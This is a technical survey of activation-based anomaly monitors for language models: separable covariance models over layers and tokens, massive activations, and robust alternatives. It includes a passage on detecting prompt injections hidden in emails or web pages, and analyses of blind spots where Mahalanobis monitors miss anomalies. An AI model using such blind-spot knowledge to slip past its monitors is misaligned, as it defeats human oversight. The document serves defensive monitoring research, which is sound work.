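A single position factor gives every direction of the residual stream the same correlation between tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) points out that similarity between whole activation vectors can't test whether this is accurate, because it adds all directions together. Two texts can have the same overall similarity between tokens even when different features produce it.

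A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. For features in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the researchers measured how much the activations rose along a feature's direction when the feature switched on, and what share of that rise remained some tokens later. The share fell at very different rates for different features. It fell more slowly in real documents than in sequences made of sentences from different documents, so part of the persistence comes from the document as a whole.

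Luo and colleagues then trained an autoencoder that learns a separate persistence for each of its 16,384 features. Most features were fast, and a small number were slow. The fast features were more active on nouns, and the slow ones on punctuation and conjunctions. The slowest features predicted a passage's subject nearly as well as features chosen with subject labels, which supports the idea that variation between topics has its own directions.

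Suppose activations along one direction are uncorrelated between tokens, while activations along another have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, falling by the same ratio with each further step. A text that stays two standard deviations from the mean for 100 tokens has a squared distance of 400 if it deviates along the first direction and 25 if it deviates along the second. A separable model uses the same token correlation for both directions, so with a compromise value of 0.5 it gives both texts a squared distance of 136.

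### Does the token covariance keep its shape across layers?

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, computed a T × T token covariance map at each layer for individual prompts. If H is the table of activations with one row per token, after subtracting the average over tokens, the map is

M = HHᵀ / D

The D hidden coordinates serve as the samples, so a single prompt is enough. Eliasof summarised each map by its effective rank, exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i is the i-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The effective rank equals k if k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero.

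The study covered 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. In 99.97% of 19,880 prompt-model pairs, the effective rank was lowest at a layer between the first and last sampled. It typically fell from the early layers to this minimum, then rose. In Pythia-410M before training, the effective rank was almost flat across layers, so the pattern is learned.

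Under a separable Gaussian model with the means removed, every layer's table is a rescaled draw from the same distribution. Rescaling doesn't change the effective rank, so the average effective rank should be the same at every layer. The maps are therefore evidence against a separable model, but they don't show which factor changes. The rank would fall at the middle layers if the feature factor were concentrated in a few directions there, and a change in the position factor could have the same effect.

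The maps also contain position means, because Eliasof subtracted the average over tokens rather than over texts. A first token with an unusually long vector could lower the rank by itself. Scaling every centred token vector to the same length reduces that problem. With this scaling, the minimum between the first and last layers appeared in 91.3% of cases, and the average rise after it shrank from 23.2 to 15.9. Repeating the analysis after subtracting each position's mean over many texts would be a better test.

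If the position factor changes, the design that treats layer and position as one combined axis can accommodate the change, but it doesn't help with the growing number of directions.

### Separate statistics for groups of positions

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) directly compares shared and separate statistics for monitoring two vision-language-action models, X-VLA and π0.5, which turn camera images and an instruction into a short sequence of robot movements. Each token position represents a movement a fixed number of steps ahead, so positions correspond across examples.

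Their detector fits a mean and a covariance to the last-layer activations at each position, computes the Mahalanobis distance at each position, and takes the largest. They compared it with a version that uses one mean and one covariance for all positions, testing both on six real-world tasks with roughly 80 attempts per model and task. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures.

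| Task | X-VLA, shared | X-VLA, per position | π0.5, shared | π0.5, per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Drawer | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Blocks | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Cups | 0.67 | 0.78 | – | – |
| Stack T | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Mixer | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

The table omits π0.5 on Cups because the paper gives its per-position result as both 0.78 and 0.58. Separate statistics did better in all 11 comparisons, although the confidence intervals overlap widely for π0.5 on Kitchen. They also improved a combined measure of precision and detection speed, where lower is better, in every case. On Drawer with X-VLA, this measure fell from 0.24 to 0.19.

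Seligmann and colleagues suggest that movements further ahead are harder to predict and need different features. However, their comparison changed the means and the covariances together, so some or all of the gain could come from the means. A separable model already has a mean for each position, so the relevant alternative is separate means with a shared covariance, which they did not test.

Image inspection methods also have to choose between pooled and separate covariances. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) pools all locations in the image, and describes an earlier method, PaDiM, as fitting a covariance at each location. Separate covariances make most sense when every photograph shows the object in the same pose.

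Ordinary text has no such fixed roles, so a covariance for every position would spend scarce data on differences that are mostly noise. Broad groups are more reasonable. Since the entropy in Cho and colleagues' experiment levelled off, the groups can widen along the text, for example positions 2–4, 5–16, 17–64 and 65–256. One model that does this without ignoring correlations between groups is, for a single layer,

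Cov(X[t], X[t′]) = B[t, t′] · G_t G_t′ᵀ

where G_t is the symmetric square root of the feature covariance for the group containing t, and B has ones on its diagonal. This is always a valid covariance if B is. Scoring whitens each token with its own group's matrix and then whitens along the positions, so it takes about as much computation as the separable score. Each group adds 34 megabytes.

With 200 texts, positions 2–4 supply only 600 activation vectors per layer, too few to reliably estimate a full covariance matrix over 4,096 coordinates. A designer would have to reduce the number of coordinates first or shrink each group's covariance towards the pooled one. Comparing the groups' scores on held-out texts would then show whether the extra matrices help.

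### Scoring only what the context does not predict

A monitor can also predict each token's activation from the earlier ones and score the error. The separable model's per-token score already does this, but with the same weights for every text. Lubana and colleagues' Temporal Feature Analysis uses attention to set the weights based on the content. The prediction for a pronoun can then use the name it refers to, wherever that name occurred, so tokens no longer need to line up by position.

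The attention module that provides this flexibility adds about a billion parameters with a dictionary of 16,384 features, according to Luo and colleagues. The errors may also be hard to model. Temporal Feature Analysis assumes that they are independent and follow the same distribution at every token, but Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this need not hold. Removing the prediction may not simplify the covariance much, because in the full method the predicted part explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, although it accounted for 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by length.

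A more serious problem is that an anomaly becomes predictable once it is in the context. Suppose a direction has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, and a reading jumps from 0 to 2 and stays there. The jump adds 21 to the score. Each later token adds only 0.2, less than the average of 1 for a normal token, so a monitor that starts after the jump would miss the anomaly.

Luo and colleagues replayed records of an AI agent through Gemma-2-2B. Some of the records contained a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in an email or web page to hijack the agent. They trained a linear classifier to recognise the injection at the end of the untrusted text, then applied it up to 350 tokens later. Fast features worked best at first, but their performance fell towards chance with distance, while slow features kept a clearer signal. The classifier was trained on labelled examples, so the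 result doesn't show that a Mahalanobis distance would detect the injection. But it suggests scoring the slow, predictable part of the activations as well as the prediction errors, with a separate threshold for each.

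## How covariance changes from layer to layer

A separable model uses the same feature factor at every layer and token position. The transformer's update rule shows which layer-to-layer changes in covariance this assumption rules out.

### What a separable model lets a layer do

Let h be the activation vector at one token after some layer, with the mean subtracted, and let Σ be its covariance matrix. The next layer outputs h′ = h + f(h). Split the update, also with its mean subtracted, into its best linear prediction from h and a remainder e that is uncorrelated with h:

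f(h) = W h + e, where W = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹

The covariances involving the new layer are then

Cov(h′, h) = (I + W) Σ

Cov(h′, h′) = (I + W) Σ (I + W)ᵀ + Cov(e, e)

In a separable model, the next layer's covariance and its cross-covariance with the current layer must both be multiples of Σ. If (I + W)Σ = cΣ, then W = (c − 1)I, so the linear part of the layer can only rescale its input. The covariance of e must then also be a multiple of Σ. The layer can still compute nonlinearly, but the results must look like noise with the same feature correlations as the residual stream.

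The same argument applies to all tokens at once. The best linear prediction of the next layer's activations must be c times the present layer's activations, so other tokens can't improve the prediction for a given token. An attention head that copies part of the previous token's vector violates this condition.

Suppose there are two features with Σ = I, and the layer adds half of feature 2 to feature 1. The covariances between the two layers are:

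| | Feature 1 before | Feature 2 before |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 after | 1 | 0.5 |
| Feature 2 after | 0 | 1 |

This table isn't symmetric, so no multiple of Σ can match it. To see the effect on a monitor, suppose both features also have independent noise with variance 0.01. In a text with h = (0, 2), feature 1 should rise by 1. Suppose it doesn't rise in another text with the same h. The weights are the same for every text, so this would be an input on which f departs from its usual linear behaviour. Under the true covariance, the expected rise adds nothing to the squared distance and the missing rise adds 100.

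A separable model with C = I and a layer factor that matches the averages predicts no change, with an error variance of 0.135. It adds 7.4 to the anomaly score of the text with the expected rise and 0 to the score of the text without it, so the monitor wrongly ranks the first text as more anomalous.

### How much neighbouring layers resemble each other

A separable model might still be a fair approximation, because residual connections carry most of each vector forward. If the update Wh is small compared with h, then I + W is close to the identity, whatever the structure of W.

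*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) measured how strongly single coordinates of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B correlate from layer to layer, using the last token of 1,000 text samples. The residual stream was recorded before both the attention and the feed-forward part of every layer. Correlations between successive recordings generally exceeded 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and they rose with depth. However, a separable model has to use the same correlation for every coordinate, and even the difference between 0.8 and 0.95 matters. For a standardised coordinate, the change between recordings has four times as much variance at a correlation of 0.8 as at 0.95.

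*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) found that the angle between activation vectors at successive layers of Pythia-410m was about 26° in most middle layers but close to 90° at the first and last. Some of the change at the last layer may come from the final normalisation, which common implementations apply before returning the last vector. A monitor should read that layer before the normalisation.

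#### Comparing covariance matrices

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compared the feature covariances of different layers directly. Their measure is

trace(Σ_a Σ_b) / (‖Σ_a‖ ‖Σ_b‖)

which is 1 if the two matrices are proportional, as separability requires. In Pythia-12B, two outlier dimensions appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. With those removed, similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart, and the covariance often changed sharply at the final layer.

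*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) made the same comparison for Pythia-1B after dropping the largest singular dimension. The layers formed blocks with similar covariances, and the covariance of the token embeddings was unlike that of any later layer.

High similarity on this measure is weak evidence that two layers are alike for monitoring purposes, because the directions with large variance dominate the score. Two layers with variances of (1, 0.01) and (1, 0.0001) score 0.99995, although their smaller variances differ by a factor of 100.

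Having the same covariance Σ at every layer is also not enough, because the covariance between layers must be a multiple of Σ too. If a layer rotates two uncorrelated features of equal variance, Σ stays the same, but the covariance between the old and new features is no longer a multiple of Σ. Chang and Bergen found strong rotation at the first layer. They fitted a linear map from the layer's output back to the token embeddings and measured the angles of the map's eigenvalues. These angles are all zero if the layer only rescales features. In GPT-2 large, the median angle was 56.2°.

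#### Features that appear at one layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on the activations of all layers so that they could recognise the same feature, or latent, at any depth. Activation vectors at adjacent layers were similar, especially in larger models. They expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on.

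Over 10 million tokens, individual latents were active at many layers. The variance of the layer index for one latent was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together. For a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of that latent's total. For a given token, a latent was therefore often active at just one layer, and that layer depended on the token.

This conflicts with a shared layer factor. If a latent is active at exactly one of 32 layers, with every layer equally likely, its activity at any two layers has a correlation of −0.03, while the stream as a whole might have a correlation of 0.95. The real conflict is probably milder, because the autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest latents for each vector, so a direction can still be present after its latent has dropped out. Lawson and colleagues also used the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues to translate every layer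 into a more similar basis, but the results were much the same.

#### Growth with depth

Uniform growth is the only systematic change that a separable model handles exactly, because the layer factor has a separate variance for each layer. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that activation vectors in GPT2-XL grow by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, becoming almost five times as long. Updates uncorrelated with the stream would produce much less growth, so the updates must point partly along the existing vector. Either uniform rescaling or growth in only a few directions would have this effect.

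Activation vectors don't always grow longer from layer to layer. They became shorter at some depths in several models from the research group EleutherAI, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes newer designs that deliberately limit the growth.

### What linear fits say about W

Several studies report that the step from one layer to the next is almost linear. Near-linearity is a much weaker property than separability, which requires the linear map to be a multiple of the identity.

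In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the next layer's variance the best linear map explains. The share was close to 0.99 in GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models. Without the noise, the layer that adds half of feature 2 to feature 1 would score 1, so this measure can't detect the problem. The score was clearly lower when Razzhigaev and colleagues predicted only the update.

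In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) fitted one linear map to all the layer transitions of Qwen2.5-3B, separately for each of 57 exam subjects.

| Transition | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Embeddings to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Most interior layers | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

Six other Qwen and Llama models had similar profiles. Most of the figure for interior layers comes from copying the previous layer's activation. On five of the models, predicting no change gave an average relative error of 0.245, compared with 0.190 for the fitted map. Squaring these errors suggests that the map accounts for roughly 40% of the squared size of the update. Some of that may be rescaling, which a separable model allows. The errors are also relative to the whole activation vector, including the mean, which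 a monitor would subtract.

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, came closer to measuring W by predicting each feed-forward block's output from its input. In three small models, the share of variance explained ranged from 0.22 to 0.996, with no steady trend over depth. Blocks with similar scores could also have very different maps. In GPT-2's third block, one output direction accounted for nearly all the explained variance, and the share explained for the median coordinate was only 0.16. Pythia-160m's first block needed 376 directions, and the share for its median coordinate was 0.89.

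The GPT-2 result looks very unlike uniform rescaling but doesn't rule it out, because a multiple of the identity would also appear to use one direction if that direction held nearly all the input variance. Repeating the fit on whitened activations would settle this. Whipp also found that gradient descent can badly underestimate linearity, with one block scoring 0.25 after 3,000 steps and 0.95 with exact least squares. Designers should therefore solve for W exactly.

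In two blocks of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, a linear map explained only 4% to 7% of the output variance. If W is nearly zero in those blocks, they meet the first condition for separability almost automatically. Separability then depends on whether the unpredictable part of the update has the same feature correlations as the stream.

That unpredictable part also affects the model's output. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) approximated each transition with a linear map fitted to similar tokens, then fed the approximation into the remaining layers. Larger approximation errors tended to change the output more, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models. Diagonal maps, which rescale each coordinate separately, worked well for DistilGPT2, while the larger Pythia models benefited from low-rank maps that mix coordinates.

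### Repairs for the layer axis

The table applies six alternatives to the two-feature example and lists what each requires for a real model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates at one token. The minimum number of texts is for a fit that estimates the means and uses no shrinkage. An accurate fit needs considerably more texts.

| Model | Entries | Fewest texts | Expected rise adds | Missing rise adds |
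|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | 8.4 million | 130 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Separable after rescaling each activation | 8.5 million | about 130 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| Separable within four blocks of eight layers | 34 million | 514 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Independent layer differences | 269 million | 4,097 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Each layer whitened | 269 million | 4,097 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Each layer whitened and aligned | 537 million | 8,193 | 0 | 88 |
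| Chain | 789 million | 8,193 | 0 | 100 |

#### Rescaling

Dividing each layer by a single number changes nothing, because the layer factor already scales each layer. Dividing every activation by its own standard deviation allows W to be diagonal, which might suit a model like DistilGPT2. This second scaling doesn't help when a layer moves information from one feature to another.

#### Blocks of layers

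Fitting a separate separable model to each block of layers allows for gradual drift. Chang and Bergen's similarity maps suggest where to place the boundaries, and the first few layers and the last one probably need their own models. Each block can also have its own position factor with little overhead. This may be worthwhile because Sakajo and colleagues found that activations within groups of neighbouring tokens are most similar in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

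The model has the same flaw as before within each block, and it also ignores correlations between blocks. With four blocks, three of the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers span two blocks, so the monitor would miss a broken correlation in those pairs.

#### Layer differences

Replacing activations with the updates between successive layers doesn't change the score from a separable covariance model, so it helps only if the covariance model changes too. One option is to give each update its own covariance and treat the updates as independent of one another and of the first layer. Liu and colleagues found only weak correlations between neighbouring updates, which supports part of this assumption.

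However, an update can depend on the current activations without depending on the previous update. In the example, the differences model captures that feature 1 often changes, but not that the change should follow feature 2. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) similarly concludes that movement between layers doesn't fully determine the computation, so its detector for reasoning errors also reads the activations themselves at selected depths.

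#### Whitening each layer

The earlier model for groups of token positions also works for layers:

Cov(h_l, h_l′) = A[l, l′] · G_l G_l′ᵀ

Here G_l is a square root of the feature covariance at layer l, and A has ones on its diagonal. Multiplying G_l by any rotation leaves the covariance at layer l unchanged but changes the covariances between layers, so the choice of square root matters. In the example, the symmetric square root barely distinguishes the two texts, but rotating it by 14° to line up the whitened features of the two layers almost recovers the true scores.

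Even after alignment, this model assumes that every direction persists equally well from layer to layer, and the results of Lawson and colleagues give reason to doubt this. Alignment also needs plenty of data, because with too few texts a rotation can make unrelated directions appear to match.

#### A chain of layers

A chain predicts each layer from the one before and scores the error:

d² = h_1ᵀ Σ_1⁻¹ h_1 + Σ_l (h_{l+1} − M_l h_l)ᵀ Q_l⁻¹ (h_{l+1} − M_l h_l)

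Here M_l is I + W for that layer and Q_l is the covariance of the prediction error. The chain places no restriction on W and takes about twice as much computation as the separable score.

A model that predicts each layer from the one before it assumes that earlier layers add nothing to the prediction. This is exactly true for the activations of all tokens together, because they determine the next layer. But a linear prediction at one token leaves out the other tokens and all nonlinear effects, and older layers may carry some of that missing information. In *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026), 46.4% of the dominant linear links between attention heads spanned three or more layers. Those links concern the activations of heads rather than the residual stream, but they are a reason to check whether adding an older layer improves the prediction.

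The main obstacle is the number of texts required. Reducing the activations from 4,096 coordinates to 256 lowers the minimum from 8,193 texts to 513. Sharing one map and one error covariance across 30 interior transitions would lower the minimum for those two matrices to about 275 texts, even with all 4,096 coordinates. This is worth trying because Kayal and Dashti got a good fit with a single map, although the first layer of the chain would still need its own covariance.

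When only a few hundred texts are available, a sensible compromise is to shrink each M_l towards a multiple of the identity and each Q_l towards a multiple of one shared matrix. Full shrinkage gives a separable model if Σ_1 is also a multiple of the shared matrix. The designer can relax the shrinkage only as far as doing so improves predictions on held-out texts.

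## Extreme activations and departures from the Gaussian model

The models so far describe ordinary activations by a mean and a covariance, which would be enough if activations were Gaussian. But most language models have a few activations thousands of times larger than the rest, and the others form clusters instead of a single bell curve.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls activations massive if they are above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median size in the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the about 40,000 activations in one layer of a short text were massive. They were in coordinates 1,415 and 2,533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B had them only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B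 also had them at other delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of".

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these spikes through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values, the residual stream carries them through the middle layers almost unchanged, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the spikes appear at layer 7 and disappear at layers 35 and 36. Whether a token spikes depends much more on its position than on which token it is. In every model tested, over 98% of vocabulary items spiked as the first token, but they rarely did so later in the text.

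The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This steers almost any first token towards a direction that one feed-forward block amplifies strongly. Full stops and line breaks end up in the same direction because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

Researchers disagree about how the amplification works. Sun, Canziani and colleagues assume that the block's gate passes its input through nearly unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found this approximately true in only one of six models. In their account, a single coordinate of the block's input triggers the amplification. In Llama 3.2 1B it is coordinate 894, which was 8.8 at the first token of one text, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. When they fed the block random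 vectors, moving the largest value to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1,742 did not. In both accounts the output grows with the square of the input, which may be why tokens tend to spike fully or not at all.

A token with massive activations usually becomes an attention sink, which receives much of the attention from later tokens regardless of its content. The model normalises each vector's length before computing attention, so a few huge coordinates make the rest relatively small, and the resulting vector is nearly the same in every text. The weights in an attention head must add up to 1, so when no token is relevant, the head can put them on this one.

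Attention sinks can form without activation spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with an extra normalisation after each block. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of attention sinks barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. Gates that depend on the current activations nearly removed both the spikes and the sinks.

A designer has to locate the spikes separately in each model. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three Pythia-410m models that differed only in random seed, and found that their sets of three largest coordinates did not overlap. Within a model, the coordinates stayed the same across ten unrelated passages. The sink was not always the first token. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, gave small models a separate, protected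 stream for their output, and the first-token spike reappeared there. Normalising the queries and keys in attention shrank the spikes considerably.

### How one extreme cell distorts a separable fit

Extreme activations also vary more than others, so subtracting the mean is not enough. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, while ordinary activations had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6. Its variance was therefore about 80,000 times the usual value.

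This extra variance occurs only in certain coordinates, at certain tokens and in certain layers. A product of three variances can't represent that, because a larger entry in A raises the variance of everything in that layer, a larger entry in B raises it for everything at that token, and a larger entry in C raises it for that coordinate at every layer and token.

Consider two layers (one before the spike appears and one after), two tokens (the first and a later one) and two coordinates (one that spikes and one that doesn't). All eight activations are uncorrelated. Seven have variance 1, and the spiking coordinate has variance 1,090 at the first token after the spike appears. The maximum likelihood separable fit is:

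| How many of the spike's layer, token and coordinate the cell shares | Cells | True variance | Fitted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| One | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Two | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| All three | 1 | 1,090 | 303 |

Suppose the spiking coordinate has a value of 4 at the later token, after the spike has appeared at the first token. This value is four standard deviations from the mean and should add 16 to the score, but it adds only 0.5. Normal values in the cell that shares nothing with the spike add 3.3 on average instead of 1.

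The damage is narrower in an array of realistic size. For example, one layer might have 100 tokens and 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, with one cell at 80,000 times the usual variance. At the other 99 tokens, the fitted variance of the affected coordinate is then about 780 times its true value, but the fitted variances of the other coordinates are right to within 3%. A deviation of 28 true standard deviations in the affected coordinate at one of those tokens would add only 1 to the score.

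Fits that minimise squared error do much worse, because the extreme cell's squared variance is 6.4 × 10⁹, while the squares of all the other variances add up to about 410,000. The leading term of a Kronecker expansion would therefore describe little besides the extreme cell.

### Spikes that stay put and spikes that move

A spike at a fixed position does little harm. If every text begins with the same start marker, the monitor already excludes that position. Qwen3-4B has no such marker, but Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that its first-token vector had nearly the same length and direction for different inputs and across the middle layers. Subtracting the mean at that position removes most of the spike, and dividing the activation by its own standard deviation normalizes the rest.

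Spikes at delimiters occur at different token positions in different texts. Suppose a coordinate is normally about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but jumps to 800 at the first full stop. If 5% of texts have their first full stop at token 12, the mean at that position is 40, which is far from the value in any text. The variance is about 0.05 × 0.95 × 800² = 30,400, compared with 0.25 without the spikes.

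A harmless text with its full stop at token 12 then has 19 added to its score. A reading of 50, a hundred standard deviations from the usual value, adds only 0.003, whereas a normal reading of 0 adds 0.05. The anomaly therefore makes the text look slightly more typical.

### Clusters and heavy tails

The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever normal activations form separate groups. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted mixtures of 1,000 to 32,000 Gaussians to single layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, each Gaussian with its own mean and ten main directions of variation. Some Gaussians covered a single word, such as "in", across different contexts, while others covered a broad subject, such as films. Llama's clusters mostly corresponded to subjects, while Gemma's tended to correspond to particular tokens. A mixture model returns clusters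 even when the data has no separate groups, but these clusters had recognisable content, and nearby ones often shared a theme.

A pooled mean and covariance can miss unusual activations when the texts fall into distinct groups. If a coordinate has mean −3 in one group and +3 in an equally large group, with variance 1 in each, the pooled mean is 0 and the pooled variance is 10. A reading of 0 then gets the lowest possible anomaly score, even though it is three standard deviations from each group's mean.

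The groups can also differ in covariance, like the nouns and function words in the earlier example. A pooled covariance can then miss a text that is unusual for every group. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 1.9 and 0.1 in English prose, and 0.1 and 1.9 in computer code. With equal numbers of each, both pooled variances are 1, so the reading (1, 1) scores 2 under the pooled covariance, compared with 10.5 under the covariance of either group.

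Even within one group, extreme values may be more common than a Gaussian predicts. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports such heavy tails in the final-layer features of several image classifiers, after subtracting each class's mean. The lengths of the feature vectors also varied far more than a Gaussian model predicts.

Heavy tails also undermine tests of separability. In simulations, *Asymptotic testing of covariance separability for matrix elliptical data* (2026) found that the Gaussian likelihood-ratio test had the intended error rate only when the data were normal. If activations have heavy tails, a rejection may be due to the tails rather than to a non-separable covariance.

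### Why rare but harmless texts score high

A pooled covariance is an average weighted by frequency, so common texts largely determine it. Suppose 1% of normal texts are in a rare language and, after whitening, their variance at one token is four times that of other texts in 1,000 of the 131,072 directions and the same in the rest. The pooled variance in those 1,000 directions is then 1.03 times that of the other texts, so the rare texts score about 2,900 too high on average, or 5.6 standard deviations of a normal score.

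Setting the threshold on held-out texts does not fix this. If the threshold flags 1% of all normal texts, it flags about 98% of normal texts in the rare language and hardly any others. The monitor is then useless for speakers of that language, even though its overall false positive rate looks fine.

With only 200 calibration texts, there is also a 13% chance that none comes from the rare group, which can push that group's scores even higher. For example, the monitor that Feng and colleagues tested flagged almost every harmless Swahili conversation until they added some to its calibration set. Designers should therefore report false positive rates separately for each language and task.

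### Remedies and their costs

#### Removing sinks and spikes

The easiest remedy is to leave out the tokens whose activations spike. The monitor then can't detect anything unusual at those tokens, which may include line breaks and other markers in a chat template. This matters if the monitor reads the template tokens at the end of a prompt.

Dropping the spiking coordinates instead removes only two of 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B, and a separate check on spike size can cover part of what is lost. A missing spike would be a sign of a serious problem, because setting four massive activations to zero destroyed LLaMA2-7B's predictions. Setting those activations to their averages changed almost nothing.

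#### Robust scaling and trimming

Using the median and a robust measure of spread stops rare spikes from inflating the variance estimate. In the full-stop example, the scale at token 12 would stay near 0.5, but a harmless full stop there would add (800/0.5)², or about 2.6 million, to the score. Clipping every scaled reading at 5 limits that addition to 25 if the coordinates are uncorrelated, but it also makes an enormous anomaly indistinguishable from a moderate one.

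The robust estimator of Mayrhofer and colleagues searches for the subset of texts whose separable fit has the smallest determinant and ignores the rest. With 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, it can withstand up to 35 corrupted texts out of 200, or 935 out of 2,000. But it discards whole texts, so it can't remove a spike that occurs in every text. It may also discard rare kinds of harmless text, which would make false alarms on them more likely.

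*Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) reviews methods that look for individual extreme values in a table or tensor. These methods lack some of the usual invariance, so their results can depend on the choice of basis. This dependence is acceptable for massive activations, which stay in fixed coordinates, but it may matter for anomalies spread over many coordinates.

#### Normalising vector length

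Müller and Hein's method, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance. They tested it on 44 image classifiers, with thresholds that flagged 5% of normal images. The average share of anomalies missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and only three models did worse.

Without normalisation, longer vectors got higher scores whether or not the image was anomalous, so the detector missed anomalies with short vectors. Normalisation also made the covariances of different classes more alike. For one classifier, it spread the false alarms more evenly, from 634 of the 1,000 classes to 728. In two of the three models that did worse, the vector lengths were already close to what a Gaussian predicts.

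Dividing each vector by its length discards any information in the length. In language models, a few massive activations can also dominate the length. In LLaMA2-7B, two of them give the first token's vector a length of about 3,000, whereas 4,096 ordinary coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.5 give a length of about 32. Dividing by the length would make ordinary variation at the first token about 90 times smaller than elsewhere, so it makes sense to drop the coordinates with massive activations before normalising.

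#### Heavy-tailed matrix distributions

The matrix-variate t distribution keeps the separable covariance but divides it by a random weight for each table, as *Robust bilinear factor analysis based on the matrix-variate t distribution* (2024) explains. The weight τ follows a gamma distribution, and smaller values of its parameter ν give heavier tails. When fitting the factors, a text with squared distance d² counts with weight

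(ν + p) / (ν + d²)

where p is the number of variables, so extreme texts have less influence.

With the factors fixed, the density still depends only on d², so it ranks texts in the same order as a Gaussian does. If the threshold comes from held-out scores, the heavier tails affect the alarm only by changing the fitted factors. The single weight for each table also can't account for one extreme cell or for several clusters.

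#### Mixtures

A mixture can handle both kinds of group difference because each cluster has its own mean and covariance, but it needs a lot of data and storage. Shafran and colleagues fitted their largest Llama mixture, which models one layer, to 100 million activations. Its means and main directions contain 1.4 billion numbers. They used their mixtures to interpret and steer models, so the results don't show how well a mixture detects anomalies. Müller and Hein report that attempts to add Gaussian mixtures to already trained classifiers had not succeeded on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

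A designer with a few hundred texts could divide them into a few known groups, such as English, other languages and code. Each group would have its own mean, and its covariance could shrink towards a shared one. The monitor would score each new text against the group that fits it best. However, each added group would make the monitor more likely to miss anomalies that resemble that group.

#### Nearest neighbours and flows

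Nearest-neighbour scores measure the distance to the closest calibration examples, so they assume no particular shape for normal data. But ordinary distance gives no extra weight to the narrow directions unless the designer whitens the data first, which again requires a covariance estimate. A few hundred texts also cover a space of thousands of dimensions thinly. In Müller and Hein's comparison, a nearest-neighbour detector missed 48.9% of anomalies, more than either version of the Mahalanobis distance.

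A normalising flow is a neural network that learns an invertible transformation from normal data to a Gaussian. Like whitening, it standardises the data, but it can also be nonlinear, so it can represent clusters and heavy tails. Training a flow takes far more data than estimating a covariance, and with 200 texts the network could easily overfit the calibration set.

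## How well existing monitors detect anomalies

A limited search for papers since 2025 found none that fit a separable covariance over the layers and tokens of a language model. The closest studies analyze one layer at a time. *In Machina N400* (2025) computed a covariance matrix for each layer of Phi-2, a small language model, to study how it responds to sentences that end in a nonsensical word. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) compared activations on 100 normal and 100 attack prompts and found the differences concentrated in a few layers.

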